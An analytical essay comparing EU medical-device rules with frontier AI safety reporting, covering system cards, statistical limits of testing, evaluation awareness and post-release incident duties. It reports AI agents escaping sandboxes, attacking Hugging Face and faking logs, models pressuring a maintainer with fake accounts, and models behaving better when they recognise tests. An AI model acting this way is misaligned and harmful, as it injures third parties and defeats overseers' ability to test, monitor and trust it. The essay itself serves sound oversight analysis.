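| Requirement | The model cannot replace rare expert talent in developing novel weapons |
| Does it apply? | Yes, the model already has CB-1 capabilities |
| Method | Tests run by people and automated tests, including the design of RNA sequences |
| Standard | Anthropic's own threshold |
| Result | Below CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty" |
| Evidence | System card, pages 17–32 |

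A reviewer could find the evidence quickly from this row. But Anthropic itself wrote the requirement and updated the CB-2 threshold between its February and August risk reports, whereas a device manufacturer cannot change the requirements in Annex I.

Another row would be harder to complete. Anthropic tested whether a version of the model without safety training could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appears saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to be informative. Those are fair objections, but they also mean the test cannot show that the model is below the threshold. In a device file, the manufacturer would have to run a better test or justify release on other grounds.

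### From hazard to control to test

For cyberattacks, a reader can follow the card from the hazard to the safeguards and their tests. Anthropic describes the safeguards on page 45, reports tests of the model's abilities over the next six pages, and then covers which requests the safeguards should block and how well they resist attack. The section on biological weapons has headings for the model's abilities but none for tests of the safeguards. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so a reader has to look elsewhere for evidence that they work.

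A safeguard can also pass its tests but not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in the August Risk Report. The company introduced the filters in May 2025, but they did not run on the contractor chats until April 2026. A table listing every place where people use the model, with a recent log from each filter, might have revealed this gap, which no test of the filters' accuracy could have shown.

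The card does include some figures from actual use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (individual outputs). Ten million completions could still include almost 1,000 such cases, so a reader would need the total and a description of the worst cases to judge the risk.

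### The argument behind a "low" risk

The dose app's maker expressed its residual risk as a number. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions, as "low". The rating was "very low" until August, and Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It is good that Anthropic changed its rating in response to evidence, but a reader cannot tell how much the risk has risen.

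The argument for the rating is in the Risk Report, which looks much more like a safety case than anything in the device file. Anthropic sets out eight numbered claims over about 40 pages, followed by a list of limitations. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the report also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons, but with less formal arguments. Cyberattacks by users are not among the three main threats, although the card describes the model as Anthropic's strongest yet at cybersecurity.

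In Claim 3, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed. It offers four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff designed training to produce misalignment, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. It considers that each reason alone makes such a misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

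The combined strength of four moderate reasons depends on how independent they are. Suppose the evidence behind each would miss a hidden misalignment half the time. If the failures were independent, all four would miss it in one case in 16. If they shared a blind spot, such as being unable to catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, all four could miss it in as many as half of cases. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

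The appeal to earlier models also resembles the Nimrod team's faith in 30 years of flying, though Anthropic does not rely on experience alone and warns that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. The problem becomes more serious when the company reuses the argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the "low" rating and refers readers to the August report, which covers the period to 15 July.

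### Comparing Anthropic's card with OpenAI's

OpenAI arranges its cards differently, and it changed the order within three months. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, begins its assessment of dangerous capabilities on page 71, after sections on health, hallucinations and alignment. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has the assessment near the front. Anthropic's format is more stable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites section numbers that match those in the company's September card.

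OpenAI and Anthropic also use the word "critical" for different things. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which concerns what the model can do (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Anthropic reports no "critical-severity jailbreak" for Opus 5.5, meaning that it has found no very serious way around the safeguards. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and still have no known critical-severity jailbreak.

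OpenAI's and Anthropic's judgements on AI research are also hard to compare. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. A reader cannot tell from these statements whether OpenAI has the more capable model or the lower threshold.

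Shared tests help a little. Both companies report results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, but a fair comparison also requires the same test version and settings. Anthropic usually takes other developers' scores from their publications or from public leaderboards, so the scores it compares can come from tests run with different settings.

Length is another difference. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". A longer card gives an expert more to examine, but it does not help anyone find a missing test without a list of the tests it should include.

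### Scores for developers' safety frameworks

The thresholds in a system card come from the developer's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It published each of the 780 scores with the relevant quotations, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

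Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest for governance, where the median company scored 20 per cent and the best practices together would have scored 75 per cent.

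Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, and phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

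The scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from these promises, that they scored the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. Several companies have revised their policies since the study. It is most useful as a source of headings, because it shows which commitments at least one developer has already accepted.

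### Standards for reporting evaluations

A narrower approach is to standardise how developers report each test. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed one such standard, STREAM, for chemical and biological evaluations, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions, and comes with a three-page template.

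Such a template would suit the influence test that Anthropic found inconclusive, even though STREAM was first written for a different hazard. Anthropic would have to state what score would have counted as a pass, how people perform on the test, and what it did after the inconclusive result. A template cannot make a poor test valid, but it would let readers check whether two developers' results are comparable.

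There also needs to be a standard place to record corrections. OpenAI keeps a public change log for the GPT-6 Astra card. Six days after publication, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Without the log, a reader who had downloaded the first version might not know that the explanation had changed.

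### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A list of prompts that defeat a biological-weapons filter would help attackers, and publishing test questions could let future models learn the answers. Competitors would benefit from details of the training method. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gives two grounds for redacting text: publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Anthropic gave the same grounds in February 2026.

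Neither reason explains the lack of a benefit-risk section or an index of requirements, since both could be written without revealing a dangerous prompt or a training method. The pace of releases explains some gaps better. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several updates and addenda to its GPT-6 cards from the autumn. But a fixed set of headings would save time after the first use, because much of the text would stay the same from one model to the next.

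The device regime gives the notified body a confidential file and, for the riskiest devices, gives the public a checked summary. Anthropic has tried part of this arrangement. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on information that readers cannot see.

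METR's test of Opus 5.5 was more limited. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, half the time that the Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. It looked mainly at whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and did not check compliance with the company's thresholds. METR received no payment, whereas a device manufacturer pays its notified body. However, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, while a device manufacturer does not edit the notified body's verdict.

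Copying the device regime completely would leave the public with less information than it has now. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was initially sceptical of such reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. Under the device regime, the gap in the biological filters might have stayed in a confidential file. Developers should therefore keep publishing system cards and also give a reviewer the complete evidence.

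The reviewer would need time before general release to compare the card with the full file, and a limited preview could provide it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes showing the model's capabilities to the US government before launch and, at the government's request, releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners. During such a preview, a reviewer could make the comparison and publish its own conclusion, which the developer could correct for factual errors but not rewrite.

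## What could replace clinical evidence: the 2026 biology trial

The Model Report and Anthropic's system card lack an equivalent of clinical data, which show how a device performs in people. The closest equivalent AI researchers have produced is a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus, about half of them with help from language models.

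### How manufacturers evaluate clinical data

Article 61 and Annex XIV of the MDR set out the procedure for a clinical evaluation. The manufacturer starts with a plan that names the intended patients, the expected benefits and the outcomes that will measure them. The plan also states how the manufacturer will judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The manufacturer then searches for existing data, appraises each study and fills any gaps with clinical investigations, which are studies of the device in people. Finally, it weighs all the results together, including the unfavourable ones.

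For the dose app, the plan might call for comparing overdoses in wards that use the app with overdoses in wards that use the hospital's current method. Even a careful study from a children's hospital would fail the appraisal, because the app is only for adults.

The MDR lets a manufacturer use laboratory and bench tests alone if it can justify why clinical data would not be appropriate. This exception does not cover the riskiest products, implants and class III devices, whose makers normally have to run a clinical investigation unless they can rely on data from an equivalent device.

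A clinical investigation needs a defined group of patients, a measurable outcome, something to compare the device with, and harms frequent enough to count. The dose app meets all these conditions. A developer assessing the risk of a biological attack can at least compare a model with an ordinary internet search. But the developer cannot recruit terrorists or let anyone complete a weapon, and there are too few real attacks to count.

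### Beginners in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found substitutes for most of what was missing. They recruited people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, to stand in for attackers. These participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and worked with a virus not known to cause disease instead of a weapon.

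Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups, who could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. All participants received four hours of training in using language models beforehand, but none in laboratory technique. For each task, they were given a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and had to work out the rest.

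The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the work began, was completing the middle three tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
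| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Succeeded at a typical task, estimate from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. It had less success assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

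### What the null result leaves open

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, or roughly 14 and 31 people. Only nine people in the whole trial finished. The interval for the main outcome is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

If a developer had promised that its model would not double a beginner's chance of success, the trial could not have shown that the developer kept that promise. If AI made no difference and 6.6 per cent of each group finished, researchers would need about 620 people per group, eight times as many as took part, for a 90 per cent chance of ruling out a doubling.

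The pooled estimate is more informative because it uses all five tasks, and it suggests a modest benefit. But Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished.

The trial also provides little evidence about newer models. Most of its models date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released several generations. A model that no longer gets DNA sequences wrong would remove one of the main obstacles the participants faced. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

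The trial also does not settle what happens with skilled users. Trained biologists can tell good suggestions from bad ones, which beginners often cannot, but they also need less help, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns the work of rare experts, and a trial with undergraduates provides almost no evidence about that.

Some other features of the trial made the work harder than it would be for an attacker, and some made it easier. Participants could not study at home or ask a friend for help, but they had a free laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project.

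An eight-week trial is also too slow for developers that release models a few weeks apart. Tests on a computer are much faster. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. They found that an early variant, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. An eight-week laboratory trial that began on 26 October would have ended more than a month after the release, too late to lead to that correction.

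But SecureBio's benchmarks do not measure whether a person can do the work by hand, which is where most of the Boston participants failed. Manual skill may also become less important, because a beginner's lack of it would no longer be a safeguard if a robot did the pipetting. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using three harmless organisms.

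The two methods would be more useful together. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial every year or so, since one trial gives only one data point, and run the quick tests on the same models. They could then see whether more beginners succeed when the models score higher on the tests.

### Three million tests without a failure

Some safeguards should fail so rarely that a developer hopes to see no failures at all in testing. If each test independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is

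(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* is about 3, and the limit is 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, the developer can say that the rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. The 150,000 calculations for the dose app and the 30 million years of observation for a catastrophic event both come from this rule.

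No device manufacturer could run a clinical study with three million patients, but an AI developer could more easily run three million tests. They would cost €30,000 at one cent per question, or €15 million if they were long tasks at €5 each. If the grading software wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, people would have to read 3,000 transcripts, which is also feasible. It would be harder to meet the formula's assumptions that the tests are independent and represent real use.

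Developers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of questions. Suppose three million tests consist of 300 questions, each in 10,000 versions. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others, so the extra versions add little information. Statisticians use a rough correction for this:

Effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of versions per question, and *ρ* measures how similar the results for the same question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the three million tests provide about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. The developer could then claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 rather than one in a million.

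Unlike patients in a clinical study, attackers also try to cause a failure, and they choose what they type. Suppose one phrasing in ten million gets past a safeguard. A developer that tries three million phrasings at random has a 74 per cent chance of finding none that works. If it then claims a rate below one in a million, the claim is correct for random phrasings. But an attacker who keeps rewriting the request needs to find a working phrasing only once.

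A clean run of random tests is evidence only about ordinary use, so the developer still has to measure attackers' effort, as Clymer and colleagues propose. When the developer changes the model, the test evidence goes out of date and the count of tests starts again.

### Models that recognise a test

In drug trials, researchers often hide from patients whether they are receiving the drug, because knowing can change how patients feel and what they report. Similarly, a language model may behave better in a safety test than it would in use if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

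The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access during a practice hacking challenge. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the challenge that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

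Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated challenges to see how often eight models would do something similar (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the later models' much lower attack rates to better alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, and the later models did so much more often. Even without this doubt, no attacks in, say, 300 runs would only put the rate below 1 per cent.

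Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might act more carefully if it believed real people were involved. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. That seems right, because in the original incident Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated and attacked them.

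Asking a model about its conduct cannot replace observing it, because its answers can mislead the developer. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes that Mythos 5 used to continue its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of these additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm, but it attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. When the notes also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

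A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, never mistakes real use for a test, and recognises a share *a* of tests. If testers observe misbehaviour at rate *o*, the rate in use is

*r* = *o* / (1 − *a*)

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour seen in tests | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |
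| 99% | 1% | 100% |

The same correction applies when the tests find no failures. If the model recognises 90 per cent of three million tests as tests, only 300,000 are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to one in 100,000.

The first row uses a figure from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, an AI judge concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. That choice was not necessarily about whether to misbehave, so the row is only an illustration. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

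A developer may not know how many tests its model recognises. In its system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, who relays these findings, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already aware of tests without always saying so. If he is right, a transcript with no mention of a test does not show that the model believed the situation was real. OpenAI also studies a broader category it calls "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it. Researchers can look for metagaming without first establishing whether the model believes it is in a test, but OpenAI warns that this too may not remain readable in the model's reasoning.

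A more direct method is to run the same test twice and change only the clue that it is a test. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 34 per cent may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test without the extra line. But the experiment takes little work compared with a laboratory trial, and a safety file could be required to include one for every important test of behaviour.

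Testers can also make their tests more realistic and check whether they have succeeded. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al.) reported that none of the models could reliably tell the test runs from real deployment data. By October, GPT-6 Astra noticed simulations so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of part of their investigation. A developer would have to repeat the check for each new model.

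### What counts as a valid test under the Code

The Code of Practice requires signatories' main evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct within the test's own setting. Signatories can support it with large enough samples, controls for other explanations, and measures to keep test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Signatories can support it by documenting how the test differs from the real world. Manufacturers appraise clinical studies in much the same way, checking whether a study was sound and whether it applies to their device and patients.

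Hong and colleagues' trial has good internal validity, apart from the small number of people who finished. Its external validity is weaker, mainly because it used older models and simplified tasks. In Bio-Probe, one of the OpenAI tests that Turner describes, the model has to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet made public, so it cannot have learned the answers in training. But 21 is a small sample, and predicting an experiment's outcome is very different from carrying out the experiment.

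Evaluation awareness mainly threatens external validity. Even a test with thousands of runs, perfect grading and the same result every time may measure only how the model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

The European Commission also lets signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at chosen points in a model's development without meeting these standards. That is sensible for spotting changes early, but the results should not carry much weight in the final argument. In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. On that principle, a developer should not count an inconclusive trial as evidence of safety.

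Without an intended purpose for its model, a frontier developer also has to define the relevant real-world conditions before it can say how closely a test resembles them. A hazard file that specifies the attacker and the target would partly define those conditions.

### Borrowing evidence from an earlier model

Manufacturers can avoid some clinical investigations by relying on data from an equivalent device. The Code has a similar rule, under which a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk. Among other things, this can excuse the developer from using outside evaluators.

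| | Equivalent device under the MDR | "Similarly safe or safer" model under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Similar specifications, operating principles and software algorithms | No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk |
| Contact with the body | The same materials touch the same tissues for a similar time | – |
| Use | The same medical purpose, similar patients, the same kind of user | No materially different way for the harm to come about |
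| Results | No clinically significant difference in safety or performance | Benchmark scores no higher, apart from negligible or harmless increases |
| Information | Sufficient access to the other device's data; for a competitor's implant or class III device, a contract giving access to its file | Sufficient knowledge of the reference model, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models |

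The device rule works best when small differences in design have small effects. A manufacturer that makes a screw two millimetres longer can usually work out what will change. Language models are less predictable. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated challenges, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The later models were also more capable, so the benchmark condition might have ruled out the comparison. But the Code covers only *known* differences in a model's tendencies, and a developer that has not run such a test does not know of any.

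Evaluation awareness creates another gap. A new model may do better than its predecessor on a test of harmful behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested. The developer could then present the new model as safer and ask for fewer checks, even though it needs more.

Small differences between models can also add up. In the earlier example of the simulated water company, the model scored 30 per cent. Adding the safety margin of 17 points gave a total of 47 per cent, just below the 50 per cent at which tier 2 starts. Suppose the next model completes 32 per cent of attacks and the one after that 34 per cent. Each increase is only two points, but the third model's total is 51 per cent, so it needs the stronger safeguards. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it would miss the move into tier 2.

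The Code limits such chains by normally requiring the reference model to have gone through the full risk assessment itself. But because the second model is similar to the first, it can complete that assessment without outside evaluators. If it then becomes the reference for the third, outsiders will have tested only the first. The developer should therefore name the last model that outside evaluators tested in full and report the total change since then. In the water company example, three points would be enough to require a new round of tests.

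## Updates and incidents after release: the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Test results describe a product as it was when the tests ended. Hospitals then use a device on patients the manufacturer never studied, and the manufacturer changes the software. EU law therefore requires device manufacturers to keep collecting data after sale and to update the technical file with what they learn. Frontier models change faster than most devices, so their developers need to do the same. But one of the most serious AI incidents so far happened before release, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

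### Watching a device after sale

Annex III of the MDR sets out the technical file's post-market surveillance plan. In the plan, the manufacturer states where it will look for problems, including incident reports, complaints, scientific literature and public information about similar devices. It also sets the thresholds at which it will reconsider whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The maker of the original dose app estimated before sale that one calculation in 50,000 would lead to an overdose from a weight entered in pounds. It could promise to reopen its risk analysis if the actual rate turned out to be higher.

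The plan normally includes clinical follow-up, in which the manufacturer keeps collecting clinical data from normal use. The dose app's maker could ask 20 hospitals to check its assumption that pound errors are no more common among new patients than among others.

The European Union requires manufacturers of class IIb and class III devices to summarise their findings in a safety report at least once a year, and manufacturers of class IIa devices at least every two years. The report includes sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device. Readers need these figures to interpret the incidents, because three overdoses in 10,000 calculations would be much worse than three in ten million.

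Manufacturers must also report trends in less serious events if a statistically significant increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. Suppose the dose app's file predicts 50 cases a year in which the weight check delays a patient's treatment, and hospitals report 80. Chance alone would rarely take the number above 65, so the company would have to report the increase even if no patient was seriously harmed. Trend reporting requires the file to contain a predicted rate against which to compare the reports.

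Manufacturers must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must report it anyway, and may send an incomplete report first.

### Deadlines for AI incidents

Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting feedback from users and analysing usage in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must also give outside evaluators access to their models. The European Commission bars signatories from delaying publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk.

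Measure 7.6 requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. The developer can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The developer must also update the report whenever something materially undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or near miss involving the same or a similar model.

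Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The table compares them with those in the MDR, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027).

| Regime | First report due | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| MDR | 2 days for a serious threat to public health; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health; 15 for other serious incidents | Clinical investigations only, under separate rules |
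| Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Covered, since the duty applies throughout a model's life |
| SB 53 | 15 days for a "critical safety incident"; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered, but few events meet the definition |
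| RAISE Act | 72 hours for a "critical safety incident" | Same definition as SB 53 |

Under the Code, the developer then updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final version, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code has no equivalent of the MDR's trend reports. A developer describes patterns of near misses when it reports a serious incident, but a rise in minor events does not by itself require an incident report.

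### What happened in July 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents built on one of them were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. An internal team saw signs of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security staff who repaired the system did not know about the earlier signs or understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

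One of these tests measured how well models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses for customers. Agents that could not solve their tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems, and from about 10 July they broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some refused to take part because the attack was unauthorised. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets.

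Hugging Face detected the attack itself. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible but had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI investigated with advisers including the security company CrowdStrike, and published a technical report on 26 August. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a separate report the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered only 18 days of agent activity, and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's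 safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

A device manufacturer cannot limit an official investigation in this way. The national authority monitors the manufacturer's inquiry into a serious incident and may start its own. The manufacturer must also tell the authority before examining the device in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. OpenAI erased the agents' message board as a side effect of rebuilding the affected system in early July. It treated the main model more carefully after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) states that it deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

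METR has since called for deeper independent investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible and to judge whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. METR says this could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing the basic facts first. The Code's sequence of initial, intermediate and final reports would suit that approach.

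### The duties that applied

The MDR's surveillance duties would not have covered a device at the same stage, because they start when the manufacturer puts the device on the market. Suppose the dose app's maker was testing an unreleased version in its office and a network error let the app change real doses in a hospital. The company might face a lawsuit, but it would not have to file a serious incident report under Article 87. That gap matters little for most devices, since a prototype in a laboratory rarely harms anyone outside the building, but an AI agent that reaches the internet can cause such harm within hours.

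The MDR has a rule for clinical investigations that would help fill the gap. The organisation running the study must report serious harm that the device may have caused, and any fault that might have led to serious harm if nobody had intervened or if "circumstances had been less fortunate". OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A similar rule for tests of dangerous AI capabilities would have given OpenAI a reason to report that event and find out what it meant. In the PIP case, warnings had also reached people who did not connect them.

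The Code comes closer to covering the break-in. OpenAI has signed it, and a cyberattack on another company fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI could argue that these duties never applied to its research model, although the Code refers to a model's entire life.

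The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) describes only one of the two models as unreleased. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack and copied some private test data into a public dataset. If this materially undermined the safety argument in GPT-5.6 Sol's Model Report, OpenAI would have had to update that report too.

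The state laws are narrower. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

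KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less certain, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. At a hearing on 10 August, a California emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR's report revealed that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the evidence of deception but does not settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

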